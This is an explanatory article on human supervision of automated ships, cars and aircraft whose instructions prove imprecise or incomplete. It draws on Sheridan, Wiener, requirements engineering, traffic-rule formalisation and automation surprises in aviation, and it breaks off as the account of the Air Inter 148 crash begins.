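# Human supervision of autonomous systems whose instructions prove imprecise or incomplete

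## What does it mean to supervise a system that does what it is told?

In supervisory control, a person sets goals and limits, a machine does the work, and the person monitors the machine and intervenes when necessary. Airline pilots supervise autopilots this way, ships' officers supervise automatic steering, and remote staff supervise driverless taxis. The machine's instructions include anything that tells it what to do, from an international traffic rule to a number that someone dialled in a moment ago. An instruction is imprecise if it has more than one reading and its author would reject at least one of them. It is incomplete if it contains nothing suitable for a situation the machine meets. In both cases, a machine in perfect working order can follow its instructions exactly and still produce a result that nobody wanted.

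### A ship that steers 090

Suppose a ship's officer wants to travel due east along a line on the chart. The officer sets the automatic steering to 090, the compass direction for east, and the ship moves through the water at 12 knots (nautical miles per hour). A current of 2 knots is running south. The steering keeps the bow exactly on 090, but after an hour the ship is 12 nautical miles east of where it started and 2 nautical miles south of its intended line. Its path over the ground has run at about 099.5° (the angle whose tangent is 2/12 is 9.5°), although nothing on board has malfunctioned.

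The officer commanded a heading, the direction in which the bow points, but meant a track, the path over the ground. *Dead Reckoning*, a chapter of the American navigation manual *Bowditch*, works through the standard remedy with vector diagrams. The navigator draws the current as an arrow and finds the heading that, added to that arrow, gives the intended track. Here the ship must point into the current by the angle whose sine is 2/12, or 9.6°. Steering about 080 would keep it on the intended track, at a slightly lower speed over the ground of 11.8 knots.

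Manufacturers make equipment for either purpose. The international standard in BSI's *Ships and marine technology heading control systems* covers equipment that keeps a preset heading, and allows for a separate track control system that adjusts the heading for drift. The *Recommendation on Performance Standards for Track Control Systems*, from the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, covers systems that keep a ship on a pre-planned path over the ground, within the limits of the ship's ability to manoeuvre. On a bridge with both kinds of control, the same three-digit command can send the ship along different paths depending on the mode, the state that determines how the system interprets a command. A track controller would have kept the ship on the officer's line in this current. It would also have followed a line across a sandbank if the officer had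 plotted one and no other equipment had raised an alarm.

### Five tasks, and where the mistake gets in

The theory of supervisory control owes most to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. His interest began with spaceflight, where radio delays of minutes or hours prevent people on the ground from steering a distant craft directly. Sheridan proposed dividing control between these people and an onboard computer. In *Human control of AI systems*, Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) give his strict definition, in which people occasionally set subgoals for a computer and monitor it while it runs its own continuous control loop through sensors and motors. They also list the five tasks he assigned to the supervisor, in chronological order: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning.

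Planning means deciding what to do and how to do it before the machine starts. The officer wants the ship to follow a set track over the ground, and could at this stage look up the current and work out the heading needed. Teaching means turning the plan into commands. The mistake occurs at this second stage, when the officer converts the track on the chart into a heading.

Monitoring ought to catch the drift, but this largely depends on what the officer monitors. The steering display shows an ordered heading of 090 and an actual heading of 090, and an officer who watches only that display will see the two agree until the ship runs aground. To find the drift, the officer needs evidence from outside the command, such as a fix (a position from satellites or landmarks). The rules in *Dead Reckoning* require the navigator to plot a calculated position at least every hour and compare it with each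 fix. Where fixes are scarce, the navigator allows for uncertainty by drawing a circle of possible error around each calculated position. If the starting position is accurate to half a mile and the error grows by up to 2 miles an hour, the circle has a radius of 2.5 miles after one hour and 4.5 miles after two. The navigator checks the whole cone formed by these widening circles for hazards.

The later the officer intervenes, the larger the correction needed. If the officer steers 080 after an hour, the drift stops, but the ship continues along a parallel line 2 miles too far south. To regain the original line within another hour, the officer must steer about 070.5 and then come back to 080. If there had been a shoal 2 miles south of the line, the correction would have come too late. Finally, learning means recording the current so that the next plan includes it. The tasks form loops because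 what the supervisor learns goes into the next plan, and an intervention usually ends in a new command to the machine.

Sheridan's lists of tasks differ. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) lists six, including discovering when the machine fails or completes its job. *Automation*, an undated essay by Sheridan, also lists six, including an additional one, "diagnosing of problems". That task is awkward for the ship on 090, because its steering has not failed and an officer who looks for an equipment fault will find none.

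### Who writes the instructions

The example is an easy case because the officer who wrote the poor instruction also had to deal with the result. Often the gap is in something other people wrote years earlier, and the person who has to deal with it has never met them. It helps to separate instructions into four layers by who sets them.

| Layer | Who sets it | At sea | On the road | In the air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
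| Public rules | Governments and treaty bodies | COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea | Traffic law | Rules of the air |
| Design requirements | Standards bodies, regulators, manufacturers | Standards for automatic steering | A manufacturer's requirements for its driving software | Certification requirements for an autopilot |
| Operating limits | Manufacturers and operating companies, often with a regulator's approval | A company's rule on where officers may use track control | The roads and weather in which a driverless car may run | The strongest wind for an automatic landing |
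| Commands in use | Pilots, officers, passengers, remote staff | "Steer 090" | A destination | A selected altitude |

Automatic steering shows how many people and organizations can shape an instruction. IMO adopts performance standards, and two technical bodies turn them into requirements that a laboratory can test. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2019) does this for heading control and specifies the results required in tests with simulated ships. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2025) does it for track control, in a third edition published in October 2025. A manufacturer builds to these documents, a shipping company buys the equipment and writes standing orders for its use, and the officer on a night watch works with what they have all decided. Each step rests on assumptions about ships and seas. For instance, IMO applies its track standard to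 systems working at speeds up to 30 knots and turning rates up to 10° per second.

The officer can change a command in seconds but cannot change a design requirement, and may not even know what it contains. So the person best placed to notice a gap in the requirement often has the least power to close it, and can only work around it for the rest of the voyage.

### Broken parts and faithful execution

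If the same ship were in still water, but its compass read 090 while the bow pointed 9.6° further south, it would also be 2 miles off its line after an hour. The two cases would look almost identical on the chart. The distance between a calculated position and a fix measures the combined effect of current, wind, compass error and careless steering. *Dead Reckoning* explains that the navigator can't use this distance to measure each cause separately.

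The remedies differ, however. Checking against a second compass would reveal the faulty one, and repairing it would fix the problem. In the current, ten compasses would all read 090. Even if the owner replaced every part of the steering system, the ship would drift as before, because the fault is in the instruction. Much of conventional safety engineering consists of spare parts and cross-checks between them, and these don't help when the machine is already working correctly.

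The border between the two cases is not always sharp, because a good instruction allows for broken parts. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software acted on readings from a single faulty sensor, involved both a broken part and a design that made no provision for one. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discusses the limits of the concept of "automation failure" as the boundaries of the system expand. In the ship example, the system worked if it is defined as the steering equipment alone, but failed if it also includes the officer, the displays and the company's standing orders. An engineer who draws the narrow boundary can truthfully report that the automation performed as designed, but that report is of little use to a crew that has run aground. The wider boundary is better for studying supervision because it includes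 the instruction and the means of noticing that it was wrong.

### Literal-minded machines

The worry that machines will follow instructions too literally is about as old as the computer. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), raised it in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950). He compared decision-making machines to the talisman in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", whose owner wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. In the book's 1954 edition, Wiener wrote that a decision-making machine that cannot learn "will be completely literal-minded", and that people should examine the principles on which it acts before they let it decide anything for them. He did not expect learning to solve the problem, warning that a machine that learns is in no way obliged to make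 decisions that its owners would have made or would accept.

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) argues that people must expect unsatisfactory results when they work with a machine, an agency foreign to them, and communication between the two about the purpose is incomplete. Wiener warned that if the machine's action is also too fast and irrevocable to interrupt, people had "better be quite sure" that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. A person who can interfere in time has some protection against a badly stated purpose, and supervisory control is an attempt to provide that protection.

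Wiener doubted that the power to interfere was enough. He described a bottle factory with a program for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have halted the machines at any time in those six months, and lacked only the information that would have prompted it. Wiener compared this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient with sound muscles cannot stand because the body sends back no signal of its own position. Later researchers call the two things a supervisor needs observability and directability. Observability is how easily a supervisor can see what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. Directability is how easily a supervisor can change what the system is doing without taking over entirely. The officer of the ship on 090 has ample directability, since one turn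 of a dial alters the course, but very poor observability if the heading display is the only source of information.

Dekker and Woods (2024) give the current definition of literal-minded automation in *Wrong, Strong, and Silent*. Such automation cannot tell whether its model of the world matches the world it is in. It does what would be right if its model were accurate, and causes harm because the real world is different. This definition is broader than Wiener's 1954 wording because it depends only on the mismatch, so even a machine that has learned a great deal can qualify. Dekker and Woods also argue that the risk is growing as companies delegate more authority to machines. Their main evidence is the two 737 MAX accidents, which show that the mechanism can kill but not how common it is.

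Sheridan had already put the central point into mathematics. Sheridan separated the knowledge in a model from its calibration, meaning its agreement with the truth. Knowledge, measured in bits, is the reduction in uncertainty that the model provides:

K = log₂ n − Σ p log₂(1/p)

Here n is the number of possible states of the world and p is the probability that the model gives to each. For example, the sea might have four possible states: slack water, or a current running north, south or east. A steering program that assumes a ship always travels in the direction it points puts all its probability on slack water. It therefore has log₂ 4 − 0 = 2 bits of knowledge, the most that four states allow. It has the same 2 bits on a day when the current runs south, because the formula does not measure whether the model is correct.

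Calibration needs a different measure, and one that Sheridan offered is relative entropy, Σ q log(q/p), where q is the true probability of each state and p is the probability the model gives it. If the current is running south (q = 1) and the model gives that state no probability (p = 0), the measure goes to infinity. Sheridan noted that when a model updates its probabilities as evidence comes in, a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero, whatever the evidence. If a program's model leaves out the current, no amount of heading data will reveal it, so somebody has to look at the chart.

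### How much the machine does alone

Engineers have often tried to grade automation by how much it leaves to the person. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels. At the lowest level, the person does everything up to handing the job to the computer to implement, and at the highest, the computer decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. Tsamados and colleagues report that the scale has lost favour, even with its authors, and that critics object that it lacks empirical validation and does not address moral responsibility. Separate scales now exist for cars and ships.

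SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a human driver must supervise constantly, even if the car handles both steering and speed. From Level 3 up, hardware and software called an automated driving system (ADS) perform the whole driving task within stated limits. At Level 3, a person must take over on request, while a Level 4 system must reach a safe condition without help. A Level 5 system can drive wherever a human driver could.

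The stated limits form the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions the makers designed the system for. An ODD is itself an instruction, so it can be incomplete. Tsamados and colleagues raise this difficulty with a proposal to add moral conditions to the ODD, noting that complex environments contain many unknowns and keep changing.

Remote assistance is information or advice that a distant person sends to a driverless vehicle while it continues to drive itself. The person might confirm that a lane is closed, for example, but the automated driving system (ADS) still steers and brakes. If the person steers and brakes, it is called remote driving.

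Maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) is the general term for a ship that can operate to some degree without human action on board. In a review of its treaties, the IMO distinguished four degrees of autonomy: some automation with a crew ready to take control, remote control with a crew aboard, remote control with no crew aboard, and full autonomy. The ship on 090 belongs to the first degree, with an officer standing next to the controls.

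## Why can instructions not be made complete in advance?

The officer who ordered 090 could have looked up the current first. Careful planning can prevent many poor instructions like this one, but not all of them. A theory from software engineering shows the limits of such planning.

### What has to be true for an instruction to work

In the 1990s the software researchers Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson set out to define what it means to finish writing the requirements for a computer system. Their answer separates three sets of statements. The requirement (R) is what people want to be true in the world. The specification (S) describes how the machine must behave at the points where it touches the world, such as its sensors and controls. The third set (K) is what engineers know, or assume, about the world regardless of the machine. They have finished when they can show that

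K, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from K and S together.

*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) places requirements wholly in the environment. It treats a specification as a restricted form of requirement that gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about its surroundings. For a ship, the requirement (R) might be to stay on its line, and the specification (S) to keep the bow on 090. Anything the programmer ought to know about the sea must already have shaped S. Here, S can be proved to satisfy R only if the knowledge assumed about the environment (K) includes still water.

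*A reference model for requirements engineering* (Godfrey, Berry and Trefler, 2023) gives the example of a traffic light that never shows green in two crossing directions. The light prevents collisions only if drivers stop at red and their brakes work, and both conditions belong to K, the assumptions about the environment.

Three failures follow from the formula:

- R is not what people wanted. A driverless taxi that must deliver a passenger to an address can do so by stopping across six lanes of traffic from the door.
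- S omits a case. Britain's official guide for road users allows drivers to cross a solid white centre line for a short list of reasons, such as passing a stationary vehicle, and a car programmed with only that list would wait behind a fallen tree.
- K is false. An airliner's designers assume that its wheels turn whenever it is moving along a runway, and one day the runway is wet.

The airliner is a real case of Jackson's, which Godfrey and colleagues set out in detail. The requirement was that pilots could engage reverse thrust if and only if the aircraft was moving on the runway. The designers assumed that the wheels turned exactly when the aircraft was doing so, and that sensors sent pulses exactly when the wheels were turning. They therefore specified that reverse thrust should be available exactly when the pulses arrived. This specification provably meets the requirement if both assumptions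 hold. On the wet runway, however, the tyres slid on a film of water without turning, so no pulses arrived. The avionics blocked the pilot's command, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway.

Engineers can check the specification, S, line by line because they wrote it, but they have no complete list of the assumptions about the world, K. Godfrey and colleagues distinguish proving something about a model, which is mathematics, from showing that the model is correct, which takes observation. In their example of a level crossing, the gate starts to come down when a train is 200 m away and takes 10 seconds to close, so it closes in time only if trains run slower than 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. Somebody then has to ask whether a lorry already on the crossing will have time to clear it before the gate closes. For each assumption, the engineers must weigh how likely it is to fail and how much harm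 the failure would do. They may ignore power cuts where these are rare, and elsewhere add battery-powered lights that flash red in every direction. They stop when they judge the remaining risks small enough. A monitor can check assumptions during operation, but only those that somebody thought to list.

A complete specification may still be possible in some settings. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, count a driverless airport shuttle among the successes of formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Such a shuttle meets few surprises on its own track. Complete specification is much harder on a public road, where K has to cover what other people will do.

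### Rules written for people

*On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (Abeywickrama, Bennaceur and colleagues, 2022) explains that traffic law is not a ready-made specification because it was written for human readers and leaves them to interpret many exceptions, conflicts and open-ended phrases in context. For example, Rule 163 in the Highway Code's *Using the road (159 to 203)* tells a driver who has overtaken to move back to the left "as soon as you can but do not cut in". The driver must move back neither too late nor too early, but the rule gives no figure for either limit. Unlike a manufacturer, which gets only the text, learners get the rest from instructors, and much of the driving test checks that they interpret the rules as everyone else does. Sogokon and colleagues add that the examiner supplies an interpretation and watches for breaches of it.

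Instructions that include numbers can still require judgement. The Highway Code's *General rules, techniques and advice for all drivers and riders* recommends a gap of at least two seconds on high-speed roads, at least double that in the wet, and up to ten times as much on ice. At 70 mph, these gaps are about 63 m, 125 m and 626 m. The driver has to judge how icy the road is, and the right gap might be anywhere from 63 m to 626 m. *Cross-Border Legal Adaptation of Autonomous Vehicle Design* (2025) compares the British two-second gap with American wording that specifies only a safe distance based on speed and conditions, so a company that takes a British car to the United States has to work out its own figure.

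Good drivers sometimes break a rule on purpose, for example by driving briefly on the wrong side of the road to avoid a crash (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020, *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*). Legal systems differ on how far this is allowed. The paper reports that German law at the time did not let drivers exceed the speed limit even in a life-threatening situation. It also points out that the reason for a breach can matter as much as the breach. A car that speeds because it has misread a sign needs a different repair from one that speeds to get out of the way of a lorry.

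In 2020 the same researchers judged it impossible to turn written standards into formal specifications that software could check. Since then, researchers have formalised a few rules at a time. Britain's Rules of the Air run to some 15,000 words, and an early project described by Sogokon and colleagues formalised three short passages of them, including the rule that two aircraft approaching head-on must each turn right. The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, present the same difficulty because they appeal to good seamanship.

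### A car joining a road

Abeywickrama and colleagues' clearest example is advice they attribute to the Highway Code, that drivers should not "pull out into traffic so as to cause another driver to slow down". The code's rules vary in strictness by manoeuvre. Under Rule 167, drivers should not overtake when they would force another road user to swerve or slow down, and Rule 133 has similar wording for lane changes. Under Rule 170, drivers joining a road at a junction need only wait for a gap large enough to do so safely. An engineer might program the strict version literally.

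A car turns onto a road at 5 m/s (18 km/h), where traffic is moving at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), and accelerates at 2 m/s². It needs (14 − 5)/2 = 4.5 seconds to match the traffic. In that time it covers 42.75 m, while a car behind it, holding a steady 14 m/s, covers 63 m, so the gap between them shrinks by 20.25 m. In general, the gap shrinks by the square of the speed difference divided by twice the acceleration, here 81/4.

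For the driver behind to end up with a two-second gap (28 m) without ever slowing down, the joining car needs about 48 m of clear road behind it when it joins. In busy traffic, a driver who insisted on that might wait a very long time, so people join in smaller gaps and the driver behind eases off a little. The engineer therefore has to set how much the driver behind can ease off before it counts as slowing down. The table shows what happens if the driver behind brakes steadily at the permitted rate from the moment the other car joins until their speeds match.

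| Braking that does not count as "slowing down" | Gap lost | Speed at which the two cars match | Space needed behind at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3 m | 14 m/s | 48.3 m |
| Up to 0.5 m/s² | 16.2 m | 12.2 m/s | 40.6 m |
| Up to 1 m/s² | 13.5 m | 11 m/s | 35.5 m |
| Up to 2 m/s² | 10.1 m | 9.5 m/s | 29.1 m |

If the next car is 37 m back, the first two thresholds forbid the merge and the last two allow it. The Highway Code gives no reason to prefer any of them.

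Besides the threshold, the table depends on the assumption that the driver behind reacts at once. If that driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 1 m/s², the space needed rises from 35.5 m to 39.5 m, and the merge at 37 m is forbidden again. The rule is the same, but K has changed. Abeywickrama and colleagues make the general point that engineers can't specify good behaviour without assuming something about what other drivers might do, and that the safety of the whole system comes into question when the assumption fails. Read literally, the rule even permits pulling out in front of the most dangerous driver, an inattentive one who never brakes, because that driver does not slow down.

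### Writing the rule in logic

One remedy is to write rules in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. Sogokon and colleagues give the usual ones: □ for "always", ◇ for "eventually", and others for "next" and "until". The pattern □(P → ◇Q) means that whenever P happens, Q eventually follows. If P is a pedestrian waiting at a crossing and Q is the car giving way, a car that gives way an hour later satisfies the formula. Later versions of the logic therefore attach time limits to the operators, so that ◇[0,5] means "within five seconds". With these, the engineer's rule for the merge might be

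□(join → □[0,5] (braking of the car behind ≤ 1 m/s²))

A computer can now test any recorded or simulated merge against the rule, which has only one possible reading. The engineer chose the 1 and the 5, and the logic would allow other numbers.

Researchers have formalised a fair number of real traffic rules. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, covers work on following distances and overtaking under German law and the Vienna Convention, and on right of way and traffic lights at urban junctions. Another project used a related technique, timed automata, to design a machine-readable Digital Highway Code. Sogokon and colleagues describe how one group handled a German rule that an overtaking driver who moves left must not endanger anyone following. The group first had to give "endangered" a precise meaning, a step they called concretisation.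 A theorem prover then checked the reasoning built on that meaning, but it could not check whether a German judge would have chosen the same one.

*ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much such choices matter. It formalised 19 driving objectives and compared the results with people's choices between pairs of possible trajectories in 92 scenarios. Applying the rule about keeping to the correct side of the road to the car's centre point instead of its whole outline changed 69 of the resulting preferences, and agreement with people fell from 81% to 79%. A different way of deciding which vehicles count as in front or to the side changed only 23 preferences, but it changed which rule decided the outcome in 251 cases, most of which a test of the final choices alone would have missed.

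### Ranking the rules

Formulas like these do not specify what a car should do when it can't satisfy all of them. Chang and colleagues describe a real case in which a scooter rider fell from a bike lane in front of a Waymo car. The car swerved into the next lane to avoid hitting the rider and nearly entered the oncoming side of the road. Few people would have wanted it to stay in its lane.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method for handling conflicts between rules, which they used on driverless cars at the company nuTonomy. In a rulebook, each rule gives every possible outcome a score, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. The rules have an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it scores worse, there is a higher-priority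 rule on which it scores better. If avoiding collisions ranks above respecting a double white line, a car that can no longer stop for an obstacle will cross the line to avoid it.

The scores need as much thought as the order. Censi and colleagues discuss three ways to score a speed limit of 45 km/h. A car might score 1 for any breach, or the number of seconds it spent above the limit, or those seconds multiplied by its greatest speed over the limit. If one car does 46 km/h for ten seconds and another does 90 km/h for three, the first method scores them equally. The second gives the lower score to the car doing 90, with 3 against 10, and the third gives the lower score to the car doing 46, with 10 against 135.

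The order of priority can also be incomplete, and Censi and colleagues allow this deliberately. In one example, an obstacle partly blocks a car's lane. The car can stay in the lane and pass close to the obstacle, or cross the lane boundary and leave more room. If the rulebook does not rank clearance against lane keeping, neither option is better under it, and the developers may choose. Censi and colleagues think that priorities should ideally come from national regulation after public debate, with developers resolving what is left. Some of these choices have serious consequences. For example, a rulebook may give avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault priority over avoiding those that others cause. Faced with an obstacle ahead and an oncoming vehicle in the other lane, a car with that rulebook hits the obstacle.

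Debating the priority of every pair of rules is impractical. Chang and colleagues calculate that 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ orderings, so they sorted theirs into groups and ranked the groups, with safety-critical rules at the top. The resulting rulebook matched human preferences about 81% of the time, nearly as often as the median annotator agreed with the annotators' combined view (about 84%). But the best order depended on the situation. When several pedestrians walked close to the car, the standard order favoured steering away to gain clearance, while people mostly preferred the car to hold its course because the pedestrians had come too close. Orders tuned separately to each scenario raised agreement to about 86%, but a car could use them on the road only if it recognised which scenario it was in and somebody had already tuned an order for that scenario.

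Uncertainty creates a further problem, because a car can nearly always reduce its risk of collision a little more by waiting. Under a strict order of priority, it might never reach the rule about making progress. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a measure of risk and an acceptable threshold. Every policy at or below the threshold counts as equally good on that rule, so the next rule down can decide between them. If no policy meets the threshold, the algorithm looks for the one that exceeds it least. It also bounds how far its answer may be from the best one, provided that the risk does not change too sharply between similar policies. Wongpiromsarn applied the method to a simulated motorway merge, with one rule about braking by the car behind.

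In the merge example, someone must also choose how to summarise the possible outcomes. Suppose that in 100 simulated merges the car behind doesn't brake in 90, brakes at 1 m/s² in five, and brakes at 4 m/s² in the other five. The average is 0.25 m/s², the average of the worst tenth (the conditional value at risk) is 2.5 m/s², and the worst case is 4 m/s². With a threshold of 1 m/s², the manoeuvre passes on the first measure and fails on the other two. Once someone has chosen the rules, their order, the measures and the thresholds, the algorithm finds the best policy. Its result also depends on a model of how other drivers behave, and therefore on K.

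### Defining a careful driver

In 2017, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an unambiguous interpretation of the duty to take reasonable care. Sogokon and colleagues summarise it as five rules. A car must not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It must treat right of way as given by others, not taken. It must be careful where visibility is limited, and it must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

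Mobileye's researchers gave their driving rules mathematical definitions, beginning with a minimum safe distance between vehicles. Without these definitions, the rules would be as vague as the Highway Code. A simplified calculation of a safe distance shows that the definitions have to include assumed values, such as how hard the car in front can brake. Two cars are travelling at 14 m/s when the one in front brakes as hard as it can. The car behind reacts after one second and then brakes at 4 m/s², so it needs 14 + 14²/(2 × 4) = 38.5 m to stop. If the car in front can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 12.25 m, and the safe distance is the difference, 26.25 m. If the engineer assumes that the car in front never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the safe distance falls to 14 m.

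Once the companies and regulators agree on these figures, "recklessly" has a definite meaning and a car can check its compliance many times a second. The figures are a matter of social convention. Very cautious ones would again produce a car that never joins the road, while generous ones would let it brake late when the driver ahead stops unusually hard. Sogokon and colleagues note that interpretations of reasonable care must follow society's norms, which may change. They also report the criticism that RSS focuses on keeping the car from causing accidents, whereas the public wants no accidents at all. The fifth rule partly addresses this criticism, but it applies only where the car can avoid an accident without harming anyone else.

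### Keeping the car where the rules work

Abeywickrama and colleagues observed in 2022 that most automated driving systems under consideration for deployment relied on a carefully defined operational design domain (ODD) to keep the specification manageable. A narrow ODD keeps K in the formula true by excluding places where it would be false. If the company in the merging example confines its cars to streets where traffic moves at 30 km/h, the speed difference falls from 9 m/s to about 3.3 m/s. The gap lost falls from 20 m to under 3 m, so the exact meaning of "slow down" hardly matters.

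Such a boundary makes the car less useful, and its quality depends on how well its designers know which conditions matter. Engineers would have had reason to exclude wet runways or, better, change the specification only if they had realised that water on the runway could stop an airliner's wheels from turning. The weather can also change during a journey and put the car outside the boundary, so the car has to recognise the change and have somewhere safe to stop. Any useful boundary will also always contain many difficult situations. Waymo's taxis, for example, drove past stopped school buses on streets where the company had approved them to run.

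### Does learned driving remove the need for rules?

All these remedies require somebody to write rules, which many developers prefer to avoid. In end-to-end driving, a neural network trained on a great deal of recorded or simulated driving turns sensor data directly into steering and braking. Nobody needs to define "cut in", because the network learns what gaps human drivers leave.

In *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) suggested that the main reason to use machine learning is that engineers can't express the behaviour they want as explicit logic. Human drivers don't work from a complete specification either. An examiner watches them drive and decides whether they are good enough.

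Training does replace much of S. A trained system may well handle the merge better than any threshold in the table above, because drivers adjust to one another in ways that can't be reduced to a single number. But R remains, since people still want some kinds of driving and not others, and it has to enter through the training data, the reward or the tests. K also remains, as the assumption that the roads ahead will resemble the ones in the data. Godfrey and colleagues note that with learned systems S becomes informal too, which leaves less to base a proof on. In practice, according to Alves and colleagues, a wrongly interpreted reward or a change in the outside world may alter the system's behaviour in unintended ways.

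A network that imitates recorded drivers will also imitate their speeding unless somebody removes it, and removing it means applying a rule. The annotators in Chang and colleagues' dataset often disagreed, so there is no single human standard to copy. Chang and colleagues also tried to learn the order of priorities from people's choices and concluded that doing so accurately remains difficult. Censi and colleagues had earlier proposed a compromise in which a car learns local habits, such as how much room to leave beside an obstacle, while fixed safety rules stay at the top of the rulebook.

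Instructions given as numerical rewards have the same problem. In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a planner of this kind, whose designers used learning to give it foresight. A conventional planner that looks only a short way ahead can begin to overtake legally, reach a sign that restricts overtaking, and have no manoeuvre left that obeys the rule. The learned planner avoids this by giving up overtaking as it approaches the sign. Learning improved the car's compliance, but the designers still supplied the formal traffic rules and ranked them by priority.

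A score can fail to cover some cases, just as a rule can. Chang and colleagues measured how far a car had strayed from the road by the area of the car outside the drivable surface. That area stopped growing once the whole car was outside, so they added a term for distance. If an engineer had used the original measure as a reward, a car already in a field would have received no further penalty for driving deeper into it. The researchers faced a similar choice in scoring clearance from other vehicles. Scoring only the worst moment favours a car that is often slightly too close over one that is very close just once, while adding up all the moments does the reverse.

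A developer who has avoided rules everywhere else still has to define good driving in the tests. Many benchmarks combine safety, progress and comfort into one weighted score, but Chang and colleagues object that weights do not express a clear priority. In a plain weighted sum, enough smoothness can make up for a dangerous moment. They instead rank the rules and give each broken rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. This deals with priority, but the total depends on which rules the car broke and not on how badly, so a collision at walking pace counts the same as one at 50 km/h.

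Chang and colleagues used this score on two research agents, a conventional rule-based planner and one trained by reinforcement learning, while a search program looked for conditions that would make them fail. In ordinary traffic without pedestrians or cyclists, the learned agent broke at least one rule in 97% of the simulations and the rule-based planner in 77%. In near-accidents, also without pedestrians or cyclists, both broke a rule in more than 96%, but the learned agent's average error was about half as large, at 0.25 against 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1. The search was designed to find failures and even minor rules counted, so these figures are not failure rates for real roads. Neither agent is a commercial end-to-end system. The results show that which agent drives better depends on the situations and the scoring, both of which people chose.

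Chang and colleagues also describe a Tesla that moved into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, which they interpret as putting the passengers' comfort above staying on the correct side of the road. Before training the car to stop doing this, or to do it more, Tesla's engineers would have to decide how much a dry, smooth ride is worth when the oncoming lane looks empty.

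## Why are pilots surprised by automation that obeyed them?

Engineers write most of a driverless car's instructions long before it sets off, whereas airline pilots give many of their instructions in flight, sometimes seconds before the aircraft acts on them, and can see the results on their instruments. Yet pilots still experience automation surprises, in which automation does something its operator did not expect or fails to do something the operator expected. Often the equipment works correctly and carries out the pilot's command, but in a mode that the pilot had forgotten, misunderstood or never noticed.

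### From the dial to the climb

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe how pilots control a Boeing 737-300 through its flight management system, a set of computers, panels and displays that can fly most of a route automatically. Suppose an air traffic controller clears the aircraft to climb from 10,000 to 12,000 feet. The pilot turns a knob until the altitude window on a control panel shows 12,000, then presses a button to choose a mode. The mode determines which targets the computer uses and which controls it adjusts to reach them.

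In Vertical Speed mode, the pilot also dials in a rate of climb, say 1,500 feet a minute. The autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold that rate, while the autothrottle, which controls engine power, tries to hold the airspeed. In Level Change mode, the engines go to climb power and the autopilot uses the nose to hold the airspeed, so the rate of climb is whatever that power and airspeed produce.

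Either mode can take the aircraft to 12,000 feet, but the computer can change modes on the way without a new command. If the engines can't sustain a climb of 1,500 feet a minute, the airspeed falls. Once the airspeed leaves the permitted range, the computer switches from Vertical Speed to Level Change, and the rate of climb may change sharply. Near 12,000 feet the computer switches again, first to capture the altitude and then to hold it.

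Pilots can also type a whole route into the computer, with altitudes and speeds along the way. In the two most automated modes, one for the vertical path and one for the lateral path, the aircraft moves from one target to the next by itself. This saves work on a long cruise, but the pilots have to keep track of targets they may have entered hours earlier.

The same hand movement by a pilot can have different effects in different modes. During take-off in a 737-300, the autothrottle drives the thrust levers forward to take-off power. If a pilot pulls them back at 40 knots without disconnecting the autothrottle, they will move forward again. At 64 knots, the aircraft's speed alone triggers a change to a hold mode, in which the levers stay where the pilot puts them.

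Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe, in *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, argue that pilots need to know four things about every mode: what it controls, what data it uses, what its targets are, and what it will do when it reaches them or fails to. One of their examples concerns the last of these. An aircraft is climbing and has just begun to capture its new altitude when the controller clears it to a lower one instead, which it has already passed. The pilot dials in the lower altitude, but the aircraft keeps climbing and doesn't level off anywhere. In the capture mode, the system was no longer responding to new inputs of this kind, which ordinary hand flying doesn't prepare a pilot for.

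### Air Inter 148

On the evening of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 was approaching Strasbourg in darkness and cloud, level at 5,000 feet. The captain had briefed a final descent at 3.3 degrees. The pilot could set the autopilot to descend at a chosen angle, in flight path angle mode, or at a chosen rate, in vertical speed mode. Both modes used the same knob and display window. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet a minute appeared as "33", because the window left out the last two zeros.

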